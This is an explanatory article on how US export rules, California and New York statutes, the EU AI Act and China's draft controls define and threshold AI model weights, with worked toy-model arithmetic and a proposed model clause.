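# Model weights as an object of regulation: how laws define them and why the definitions are contested

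## What a model weight is and why laws refer to it

A model weight is a number inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training sets this number, which helps determine the model's output for a given input. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of weights. Its developer stores them in files, and anyone with a copy has most of what they need to run the model. Since 2023, lawmakers and agencies in the United States, the European Union and China have been writing rules on who must guard AI models, who may publish them and who may send them abroad. Many of those rules refer to the weights. Legal texts also use "parameter", usually with the same meaning.

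### A model small enough to compute by hand

Take a model with two inputs and one output:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Let the two weights be $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. The third number, $b = 0.1$, is a *bias*, which the model adds whatever the inputs are. Training sets the bias too, so engineers count all three numbers as parameters and often call the whole set "the weights". For the inputs 1 and 2 the output is

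$$0.8 \times 1 + (-0.5) \times 2 + 0.1 = -0.1$$

Changing only the second weight, to −0.3, makes the output 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3. If a bank used this model to approve a loan whenever $y$ is above zero, that edit would turn a refusal into an approval, even though the formula and the applicant have not changed. The number −0.3 has meaning only because of its place in the formula and the other numbers there.

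Engineers show the model examples with known answers and let an algorithm adjust the weights, rather than choosing them by hand. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 1 and 2 is 0.3, but the model gives −0.1, which is 0.4 too low. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04, the second by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, and the bias by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The parameters are now 0.84, −0.42 and 0.14, and the output is 0.14, which is closer to 0.3. Training a large model repeats this kind of step over trillions of words, adjusting all the weights together.

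If the algorithm kept going on this single example, the weights would settle near 0.867, −0.367 and 0.167. These weights give 0.3, the same answer as the hand-edited set of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1. So two sets of weights with no number in common can produce the same answer, which complicates any rule for deciding when two files are the same model.

The *architecture*, the arrangement of mathematical operations in which the weights are used, stayed fixed throughout. Here it is two multiplications and two additions. A large language model stacks many layers of such sums, with other simple functions in between, but its architecture also stays fixed while training sets the weights. Engineers design the architecture and write it as code, but the model's output is close to gibberish until training has set the weights.

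### The file, and what it takes to run it

When training ends, the developer saves the weights as long tables of numbers. One trillion weights stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each make a file of about 2 terabytes. At 4 bits each, the file is 0.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

To run the file, a person also needs code that implements the architecture, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbers and back), software that carries out the calculation, and chips with enough memory. The 2-terabyte, 16-bit version fills 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the 4-bit version needs 7, before counting any working space. These chips are expensive, though people can rent them by the hour. The code and the tokenizer are small, and for many models they are public.

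A model usually has more than one set of weights. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, lists several kinds: weights after the main training run, weights from intermediate checkpoints (copies the developer saves during training), and weights of fine-tuned versions. A rule that protects only the finished model may not cover a checkpoint from the week before, which can be nearly as good.

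### Altering, imitating and sharing a model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights. The training step above, which changed all three numbers, would be a small example of fine-tuning if applied to a finished model. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training a new model because the existing model keeps most of what it learned.

*Quantization* means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and changes the numbers slightly. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values. If those values run from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25, then 0.8 becomes 0.75, −0.5 stays the same and 0.1 becomes 0. The toy model's output changes from −0.1 to −0.25. Instead of using one coarse grid like this, practical methods fit a separate grid to each small block of weights and lose far less precision.

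*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, which doesn't require the first model's file. With the toy model, three questions recover every number. Inputs of 0 and 0 return the bias, 0.1. Inputs of 1 and 0 return 0.9, so the first weight is 0.8. Inputs of 0 and 1 return −0.4, so the second weight is −0.5. Nobody can recover a trillion weights from a chatbot this way. Distilling a large model instead produces a new model, often smaller, with different weights and some of the same behaviour. *Derivative models* are models that people make by altering, combining or learning from existing ones.

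*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By this rule, training a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations. Training compute describes how the file was made and can't be read from the file itself. *Capability* is what a model can do when it is run, as measured by tests, and it can differ widely between two models with equal training compute.

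The remaining terms concern who holds the file. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. A *closed-weight model* is one whose weights its developer keeps private. *Hosted access* is use of a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Most people use closed-weight models this way, without receiving the weights. Companies host open-weight models too, so a hosted model may be either open-weight or closed-weight.

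### Why the Commerce Department wanted to control weights

A government worried about an AI model could regulate the chips, the training data, the company or the finished service. The most detailed official case for regulating the weights instead is in the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls.

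The argument for regulating weights starts from how much harder they are to produce than to copy. Commerce wrote that developers can produce the weights of an advanced model only by training on vast quantities of data, with thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Copying the weights takes only ordinary computer equipment. The preamble says stolen weights can be sent anywhere in the world "instantaneously", which is a slight exaggeration because a 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, and the 4-bit version takes under 7. The difference hardly matters compared with months of training, although a security team could notice half an hour of unusual traffic.

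Weights are also hard to recover once they have been diverted. Smuggling was already a problem with chips, and Commerce cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled ones through subsidiaries in other countries. Unlike a chip, a weight file can be copied, so officials would struggle to stop further copies after a single diversion. A terrorist group that obtained one could have the model's full abilities permanently. Possessing the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in, such as refusals to help with biological or nuclear weapons.

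Last, Commerce compared the weights with the rest of the model. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or are easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. An adversary with the code but no weights has a program that produces nonsense, and it cannot train its own weights without thousands of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security put weights and chips in the same rule because an adversary could steal trained weights if only chips were controlled, or train its own if only weights were.

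Most of this holds up, but a model needs both its weights and its architecture to work, so weights stand out because they are hard to replace. They are not the only thing that is. The same preamble attributes part of the lead of closed-weight models to "proprietary algorithmic advances", meaning private knowledge of how to get more from the same computing power. Engineers keep that knowledge in their heads and notebooks, and the new control on weights did not cover it. A competitor who has the knowledge and the chips does not need to steal the weights.

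Any one weight file also loses value over time. Commerce expected foreign developers to keep releasing stronger models, and said that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would therefore be ineffective. Controlling weights delays others only until they catch up. Distillation probably shortens that delay, since it lets an imitator reproduce some of a model's capability with a smaller training run.

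A rule about where weights are physically stored also had a practical advantage, because it let Commerce control the file without restricting hosted access. A customer in Nairobi could keep using an American model through an API while the weights stayed in Virginia.

### From the 2023 order to the drafts of 2026

The legal vocabulary dates from October 30, 2023, when the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* defined "model weight" in one sentence. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but by then NTIA had quoted the definition and Commerce had used it in the export rule, published on January 15.

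That rule created a new entry on the US list of controlled goods and technologies, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models above a training-compute threshold. It did not cover published weights. The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, to pass them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them between holders within a country. It also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre used chips subject to US export law.

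The Bureau of Industry and Security softened the worldwide requirement for a list of favoured destinations. Besides the United States itself, these were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Officials would presume approval of licence applications for these places and denial for all others. (An earlier passage of the same preamble puts every application for weights under a presumption of denial, which is hard to square with this.)

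Some transfers needed no licence. The regulatory text, of which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* is an unofficial copy, contains an exception for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in a favoured destination. These companies could receive covered weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if they stored the weights in a facility that met three listed security guidelines. A French company could have used the exception to run a covered model at its own secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have used it at an equally secure data centre in France, because its headquarters were not in a favoured destination. If the Brazilian company had applied for a licence to receive the weights in Brazil, it would have faced the presumption of denial.

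Two further provisions dealt with transfers that do not visibly cross a border. US export law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a *deemed export*. Commerce waived the new licence requirement for people working at companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured destination. Without the waiver, a laboratory in San Francisco might have needed a licence before letting some of its foreign engineers open the weights file. Commerce also warned cloud providers about customers whose parent company was based outside the favoured destinations. If such a customer rented American chips to train a covered model, giving it the finished weights could be the first step of an unlicensed export, and the provider could share responsibility.

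The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and until January 15, 2026 to meet the three security guidelines for stored weights. They never had to meet either deadline, because on May 13, 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

Even so, the rule remained in place for a year and a half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined the wording in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of May 12, 2026. The web version of the press release had Commerce "announcing" a rescission, while the PDF had it "initiating" one. Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action,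 but that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the entry for weights with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication, November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the entry, ECCN 4E091, among the deletions. A provision on chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips survived. The entry for weights had been in the regulations for 22 months, and the government never enforced it. The new rule is about computing power, in particular overseas data centres that rent large amounts of it to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries.

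While the American export rule went unenforced, other laws were signed or took effect. The European Union's 2024 AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, with lighter duties for some models whose developers publish the parameters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to explain publicly how they secure unreleased weights. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a related law, the RAISE Act, that December.

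On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, cites officials and experts who describe the draft as a way to protect national security and core technologies while keeping the country open to trade. The controls, which are still in draft, would cover deploying a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but not access through an API. The US Commerce Department also excluded API access from its controls in January 2025.

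## Wording the definition: what each phrase includes and leaves out

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order defined a model weight in one sentence, which required only that it be a number inside an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, added that training must adjust the number. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but legislators reused its sentence in SB 53, which became the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. They changed "an artificial intelligence model" to "a frontier model", according to the definitions reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack.

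New York's RAISE Act now has the same one-sentence definition as SB 53. The amendment in New York State Senate (2026) bill 8828 replaced the whole text that Governor Hochul had signed in December 2025. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The definition is not yet in force, as the New York State Senate's code page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date.

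The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 export rule defined model weights in two places. A technical note under ECCN 4E091 defined "parameters" as "any value learned during training", gave network weights and biases as examples, and added that parameters are also known as model weights. Section 772.1, the glossary for the export regulations, had a separate entry for "model weights" that followed the executive order and did not require the values to be learned during training.

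The EU's AI Act doesn't define weights. To qualify for lighter duties under the Act, a developer must publish a model's "parameters, including the weights", along with information on its architecture and usage.

| Text | What it names | Where the number must be | Condition about training | Condition about outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | "numerical parameter" | "within an AI model" | none | "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" |
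| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "numerical parameter" | "in an artificial intelligence model" | "adjusted through training" | "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs" |
| SB 53 (2025) and RAISE Act (amended 2026) | "numerical parameter" | "in a frontier model" | same as SB 1047 | same as SB 1047 |
| Note to ECCN 4E091 (2025, removed 2026) | "any value" | an AI model; the heading adds a compute threshold | "learned during training" | none |
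| EU AI Act (2024) | "parameters, including the weights" | a general-purpose AI model | none | none |

China's draft export controls list weights alongside checkpoints, source code and architecture. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48), which China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) issued jointly with the science ministry, invited public comments on the draft until November 15.

### "Numerical parameter"

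The order and the state laws leave "parameter" undefined. The word clearly covers the 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 in the earlier toy model, but engineers also use it for settings they choose themselves, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next word. Temperature is numerical and helps determine the output, but it is less obviously "within" the model. The order defined an AI model as a component of an information system that produces outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques, and the code that picks the next word could easily be part of such a component. So on a literal reading the order made temperature a model weight. This did no harm, since nobody was going to secure a temperature setting. California's condition about training removes the problem, because people usually choose the temperature by hand.

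The word "numerical" excludes source code and descriptions of the architecture. The tokenizer is a harder case, because software usually builds it from a sample of text before the main training run. Its entries are fragments of words, each with an identifying number, so "numerical parameter" describes them poorly. The export note's "any value learned" might cover them.

Drafters also use parameter counts to measure a model's size. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required "at least tens of billions of parameters", without specifying which numbers to count. The total depends partly on whether it includes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each token. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers for each, the embeddings contain 524 million parameters. That is about 7% of a model with 8 billion parameters, but more than a third of a model with a billion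 other parameters. Some developers leave embeddings out when they report a model's size, so a rule that counts parameters should specify whether to include them.

### "Adjusted through training" and "learned during training"

California's wording describes a parameter, which is a place in the formula, while the export note describes a value, which is the number currently in that place. Suppose an engineer edits the toy model by hand, changing the second weight from −0.5 to −0.3. The second weight still fits California's wording because it is a parameter that training adjusts, but −0.3 doesn't fit the export note because no model learned that value.

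Editing one number in a trillion would make no difference, but someone could run a script that changes every number slightly and then argue that the file no longer contains any learned values. A court would probably reject this argument, since the new values still come from learned ones. California's wording is safer because the argument can't be made under it.

Both phrases leave out numbers that training never touches, and some of those are essential. Designers occasionally fill part of a model with random numbers, freeze them, and train only the rest. In the toy model, suppose −0.5 is a frozen random value and the right answer for the inputs 1 and 2 is 0.3. Training can then change only the first weight and the bias, which settle at 1.0 and 0.3:

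$$1.0 \times 1 + (-0.5) \times 2 + 0.3 = 0.3$$

A thief who took only the two trained numbers and used zero for the frozen one would get 1.3. The trained numbers are useless without the frozen number, even though it came from a random generator. The executive order's definition covered the frozen number, but the California, New York and 4E091 definitions do not.

Training also changes some numbers without the usual learning step. Many image models contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model. Some of these layers keep a running average of the data they have processed, and the finished model uses that average when it runs. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building models, saves the average in the same file as the weights but classes it as a "buffer" rather than a "parameter". Large language models mostly use other kinds of normalization, but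 some also have values that are adjusted without the usual learning step. These models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and a simple counting rule adjusts the routing during training so that no sub-network receives too many tokens.

A lawyer could argue that running averages are not "parameters" that are "adjusted through training", since they only record statistics about the data. "Learned during training" is slightly broader, because it requires only that the learning happen at that time. It would still be strange for anyone's liability to depend on whether a running average counts as learned.

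### "Helps determine" the output

"Helps" is necessary because no single weight determines the output of a large model. A given weight has no effect on the output for some inputs. For example, when the toy model's first input is 0, the value of its first weight doesn't matter. The phrase therefore makes sense only if "helps" refers to a weight's effect across the whole range of inputs the model might receive.

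This condition excludes *optimizer state*, the values that a training algorithm carries from one step to the next. Common algorithms keep two running averages for every weight. At 32 bits each, these take up 8 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights, four times as much as the weights take up at 16 bits. The model doesn't use them to produce outputs, so they fall outside the order and the state laws. The export note had no condition about outputs, so a cautious exporter might have treated optimizer state as "any value learned during training". Optimizer state would be convenient, but not necessary, for someone who wants to continue training a stolen model.

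The condition covers too much when it stands alone, as it did in the executive order. While a language model answers, it stores intermediate results for the words it has already processed in a *cache*, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, the cache grows by about 0.33 megabytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. These numbers are inside the running model and help determine the next word, so the order's wording arguably covered them. An export rule with the same wording might require a licence when a cloud company moves a user's half-finished conversation from Virginia to Frankfurt, even though nobody could run the model from the cache. The word "parameter" is the main thing that excludes the cache, because engineers would not call it one.

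An ordinary prompt affects the output, but it is an input. California's phrase about how inputs "are transformed" separates inputs from weights more clearly than the order's phrase about outputs. A *learned prompt* is harder to classify. Training adjusts a short block of numbers, which the software puts in front of the user's words, and leaves the model's own file unchanged. These numbers meet the conditions about training and outputs, but they enter the model as an input does.

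### "In a frontier model"

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "model weight" as a parameter "in a frontier model". The compute threshold is therefore part of the definition of a weight. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has no "model weights" under SB 53, even if it has a trillion parameters. The RAISE Act has the same effect.

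SB 1047's definition of model weights covered any AI model, and the operative provisions then referred to "the model weights of a covered model". SB 53 limits the definition itself to frontier models, but its list of incidents that developers must report still refers to "the model weights of a frontier model". The words "of a frontier model" are redundant there.

Within SB 53, the change makes little difference for a finished model, since the duties concern frontier models anyway. But it could cause trouble in other laws that borrow the definition. For example, a later law might require hospital suppliers to report the theft of "model weights, as defined in SB 53". That law would not cover a diagnostic model trained with 10^23 operations, and legislators probably wouldn't notice the gap. The narrow wording gives small developers some protection, but a threshold in the duty would protect them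 just as well.

The wording is also awkward to apply during training. Suppose a training run will use 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 90 days. It passes the 10^26 threshold on day 75. A checkpoint saved on day 74 comes from a model still below the threshold, so on a literal reading the file contains no model weights, even though the model has had more than four-fifths of its training. The act's definition of a "frontier developer" is a good argument against this reading. It includes a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power, which suggests that a model can be a frontier model from the first day. But the definition of a frontier model uses the past tense, "was trained", and a developer who wanted to avoid reporting a theft on day 74 could point to it.

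### What counts as the model

All these definitions describe weights as part of a model, so they depend on what a model is. In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that an earlier draft of SB 1047 took its definition of an AI model from a definition of AI systems, and he concluded that the bill covered nothing. A file of weights does not receive inputs or generate outputs until software runs it, so it doesn't fit a definition written for a working system.

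The final SB 1047 used that wording to define "artificial intelligence" and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined. SB 53 again used it to define "artificial intelligence model", and the New York State Senate bill did the same. Howard's objection therefore applies to a law now in force.

Both acts also describe a foundation model as something trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many tasks. A judge would easily recognise a large language model in that description, so the conclusion that nothing is covered seems too strong. The more realistic problem is that "model" may cover too much. A chatbot service often includes a separate filter, itself a trained model, that blocks dangerous answers. If the "model" is the whole machine-based system, the filter's weights are among its parameters, and they help determine what the user sees. A legislature might want to protect those weights,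 since an attacker with a copy of the filter could privately practise getting past it. The executive order avoided this ambiguity by defining an "AI model" as a component and giving "AI system" its own definition.

### The edge cases compared

The remaining case in the comparison below is the *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the original ones. Suppose one table in a model has 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. The developer instead trains two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, then multiplies them together and adds the result to the original. The thin tables hold 262,144 weights in total, about 0.4% as many as the original. An adapter saved in its own file is not "in" any model until someone loads it. SB 1047 also defined fine-tuning as adjusting the model weights of a trained covered model. Training an adapter leaves those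 weights unchanged, so it was arguably not fine-tuning under the bill.

The answers for SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models above the compute threshold. For smaller models, every answer under those two acts is no. These answers are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| Item | Executive order and section 772.1 | SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE Act | Note to 4E091 | EU phrase |
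|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | Yes | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen random weights | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Values set by hand | Yes, if inside the model | Only if training also adjusts that parameter | No | Unclear |
| Running averages in normalization layers | Probably | Arguable | Probably | Unclear |
| Optimizer state | No | No | Arguable | Probably not |
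| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Yes, but doubtful under SB 53 and RAISE before the run passes 10^26 | Yes, with the same doubt | Unclear which versions count |
| Adapters | Yes, once loaded | Yes, once loaded | Yes | Probably, if part of the released model |
| Learned prompts | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Unclear |
| Ordinary text prompts | No | No | No | No |
| Cache built while answering | Arguable | No | No | No |

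China's draft settles the case of checkpoints by listing them, as NTIA did in its glossary.

The EU phrase describes what a developer must publish to qualify for lighter duties, so a broad reading of "parameters" makes them harder to get. A company that published its main weights but withheld the running averages might not qualify. Under the other definitions, a broad reading gives the developer more to guard or license.

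### One weight and the whole set

The order and the state laws define a single weight, but almost every duty concerns weights in the plural. In its glossary, NTIA made the order's definition only partly plural, changing "a numerical parameter" to "numerical parameters" but keeping the singular verb "helps".

The definition's use of the singular causes little difficulty, because California and New York both have general rules of interpretation under which a singular word includes the plural. Quantity is the harder problem, because the definition does not specify how many weights make up "the model weights" of a model. SB 53's first type of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (secret removal) of the model weights, if death or bodily injury results. A thief who removes one number from a trillion has taken nothing useful, while one who removes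 99 layers out of 100 has taken nearly everything and may be able to train a replacement for the missing layer at a small fraction of the original cost. The act does not state where between these two extremes removal begins to count.

A minimum share of weights that makes sense for theft would be far too high for tampering, even though SB 53 names both in the same clause. In the toy loan model, changing one weight was enough to turn a refusal into an approval. An insider who tampers with a large model may also need to alter only a small share of its weights.

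The export note left unclear whether "parameters" meant any value learned during training or only a complete set. Under the first reading, an engineer who emailed a colleague in Toronto a screenshot of ten weights from a covered model would have sent ten controlled items, and Commerce is unlikely to have wanted licence applications for that. Under the second, an exporter could have avoided the control by sending the file in two halves.

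A fixed minimum is easy to check, but it is also easy to evade by sending the weights in pieces. If the minimum is 1% of a 2-terabyte file, or 20 gigabytes, someone could send the whole file in 112 pieces of 0.9% or less. A rule that adds up everything sent to the same recipient would prevent this. The alternative is to ask whether the recipient could rebuild a useful model from what they have. This fits the purpose of the control much better, but the answer may require expert evidence, and an exporter has to know it before sending anything.

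### Weights alone, or everything needed to run them

Entry 4E091 controlled model weights but not the accompanying program. Although the preamble to the export rule describes AI models as software programs, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the entry under "technology" in its control list, which has a separate section for "software". An exporter who sent only the code and the tokenizer would not have needed a licence under 4E091.

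A short definition that leaves out the code is reasonable if the code is public or easy to reconstruct. Common file formats label each table of weights and record its dimensions, so a skilled engineer can often work out much of the architecture from the file. A short definition also spares companies from treating every engineer's laptop as a controlled item.

A rule that protects only weights misses changes to a model's behaviour that leave the weights untouched. The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification. But an employee could switch off the safety filter, or rewrite the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, without changing any weights in the main model. SB 1047 handled this better because its security duty protected the whole covered model, and its definition of a "post-training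 modification" included removing safeguards, giving the model new tools and combining it with other software. The bill mentioned weights mainly in its definition of fine-tuning and in its list of safety incidents, which included the theft and escape of weights.

China's draft lists source code and architecture as well as weights, so it would cover a company that sends a partner its unpublished design without any weights. The partner would still have to train the model, but it would save the time spent finding a design that works. Many architectures are in public papers, however, and a control on "architecture" could apply to material in a textbook. China's Ministry of Commerce therefore excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. A list this broad needs such an exclusion more than a list of weights alone does.

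### How broad the text should be

The case for a broad definition is that engineers change how they build models faster than legislatures amend statutes. Adapters and learned prompts fit poorly under a definition written for a single large file, and future methods may fit even less well. Companies with a strong reason to avoid a duty will also look for gaps in the definition.

But a person who may face a penalty needs to know in advance what the law covers. Export licensing is the clearest example, because the sender must decide whether a licence is needed before sending the file. A definition broad enough to cover caches would interfere with ordinary cloud computing, and companies would either apply for thousands of pointless licences or ignore the rule.

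Some of the detail can go into guidance instead of the statute. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues discuss this choice in commentaries published by Aspen Digital, in connection with the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission can revise its guidelines much more easily than the EU can amend the AI Act, but this gives companies less certainty. The commentators expect even guidance to stay slightly behind the leading developers. That concern is fair, but slightly outdated guidance is still better than a statute that is years out of date.

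How broad a definition can reasonably be depends on the duty it triggers. If a security rule covers a few files too many, a company protects those files with the same measures it uses for the rest. The same mistake in an export rule can stop a shipment or lead to a prosecution. A drafter who wants one definition for both rules should therefore make it broad about the kinds of numbers it covers and strict about their quantity.

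### A model clause

The following clause takes that approach, with a letter after each choice.

> "Model weights" means a set of numerical values (a) that an AI model uses to turn inputs into outputs (b), if training has adjusted at least some of them (c). The term includes biases, embeddings, running averages, adapters, learned prompts and the values in an intermediate checkpoint (d). It excludes a user's inputs and anything the model calculates while responding to them (e). Part of a set counts as the whole if the recipient could use it, with anything else they hold, to reproduce a substantial share of the model's capabilities (f). A duty to prevent or report tampering covers any part of a set (g). "AI model" means a component of a system, excluding the interface, filters and other software around it (h).

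- **(a)** The clause defines the set, because the duties apply to the set. The alternative is the single parameter of the order and the state laws.
- **(b)** This keeps out optimizer state. A drafter who wants to stop thieves from resuming a training run could add it by name.
- **(c)** Training has to adjust some of the set, but not every number in it. Frozen random weights and hand-edited values are therefore covered along with the rest, while a temperature setting on its own is not.
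- **(d)** An agency could keep this list in guidance and update it. In a licensing rule, it is probably safer in the text.
- **(e)** This excludes caches and ordinary prompts, so that a provider can move conversations between its servers.
- **(f)** The alternative is a fixed share such as 1%, with a rule that adds up repeated transfers. It is more predictable, and it suits an export rule better than a security rule.
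- **(g)** Without this sentence, an insider could alter a small part of the model and stay below the minimum in (f).
- **(h)** A filter that is itself an AI model has its own weights, and a duty can name them separately.

A drafter who wants to regulate more than the weights themselves could add a second term, "associated files", for any unpublished code, tokenizer or configuration needed to run them. Each duty could then apply to the weights alone or to both.

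The definition has no compute threshold. A threshold belongs in the provision that imposes the duty, which might read "a developer shall secure the model weights of a covered model". Legislators could then raise or lower the threshold for a "covered model" without changing the definition of model weights.

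## Setting the threshold: which models' weights are covered

A law that requires developers to secure "the model weights of a covered model" must define which models are covered. Almost every AI model has weights, including email spam filters and phone autocorrect, which don't need such strict security. Lawmakers have tried four kinds of test: the computing power used in training, the number of weights, the developer's revenue or spending, and the model's rank among its competitors. Most of the laws discussed so far rely on training compute.

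### The compute thresholds

The 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Export entry 4E091 and California's SB 53 both adopted 10^26. (They differ by a hair, since 4E091 covered a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations and SB 53 does not.)

EU law has two lower thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

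The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because a licence requirement for smaller models would have achieved little. Companies already stored those models' weights all over the world, and foreign suppliers offered similar models. Government experts also expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold therefore roughly matched the frontier in January 2025, but nobody had measured a jump in danger at that level of compute. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

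### How to count the operations

The technical note to 4E091 derived the count from a single layer with $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs. One weight connects each input to each output and there are no biases, so the layer has $N = I \times O$ weights. To process one training example, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or $2N$ for the layer.

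The computer then works backwards from the error. It calculates how the error depends on each weight, in order to adjust that weight, and how it depends on each input, in order to pass the correction to the layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and another addition per weight, which makes $4N$ in total. For $D$ training examples:

$$(2N + 4N) \times D = 6ND$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so training on each example takes 6 million operations, or six per weight. In a language model each token counts as an example, which gives the usual rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token.

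The formula leaves out the operations a language model uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which grow in number with the length of the text. It also leaves out the extra work that results when engineers save memory, as they often do, by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. This adds at most one more forward pass, which would raise the count from $6ND$ to $8ND$. A run that comes to 9 × 10^25 operations by the formula could then take 1.2 × 10^26 on the chips.

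The export note based its count on the operations that training requires "regardless of the implementation", which suggests the lower figure. SB 53 bases its count on the computing power the developer used, which suggests the higher one. The same model could therefore fall below the export note's 10^26 threshold and above SB 53's. A drafter can prevent this by stating whether repeated calculations count.

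### Two models, six rules

Suppose Model A has 2.2 trillion weights but sends each token through only a few of its specialised sub-networks, so that 80 billion weights are active at a time. Model B has 500 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Both developers train on 40 trillion tokens. Only active weights enter the formula, because a weight that a token never reaches takes part in no multiplication:

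$$\text{Model A: } 6 \times (8 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25}$$

$$\text{Model B: } 6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

Someone who mistakenly used all 2.2 trillion weights for Model A would get 5.3 × 10^26, about 27 times too many.

| Rule | Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | more than 10^26 operations | No | Yes |
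| Entry 4E091 (removed) | 10^26 operations or more, weights unpublished | No | Yes, if unpublished |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | more than 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | more than 10^23 operations | Yes | Yes |
| China's draft (October 2026) | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Yes, by parameters | Yes, by operations |

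These figures don't show which model is more capable. Model A has more than four times as many weights to store what it learns, while Model B uses six times as many on each token. They could easily score about the same on tests, yet California and New York would regulate only Model B. Model A's design is popular because it makes models cheaper to train and run, so the developer may not have been trying to avoid the law.

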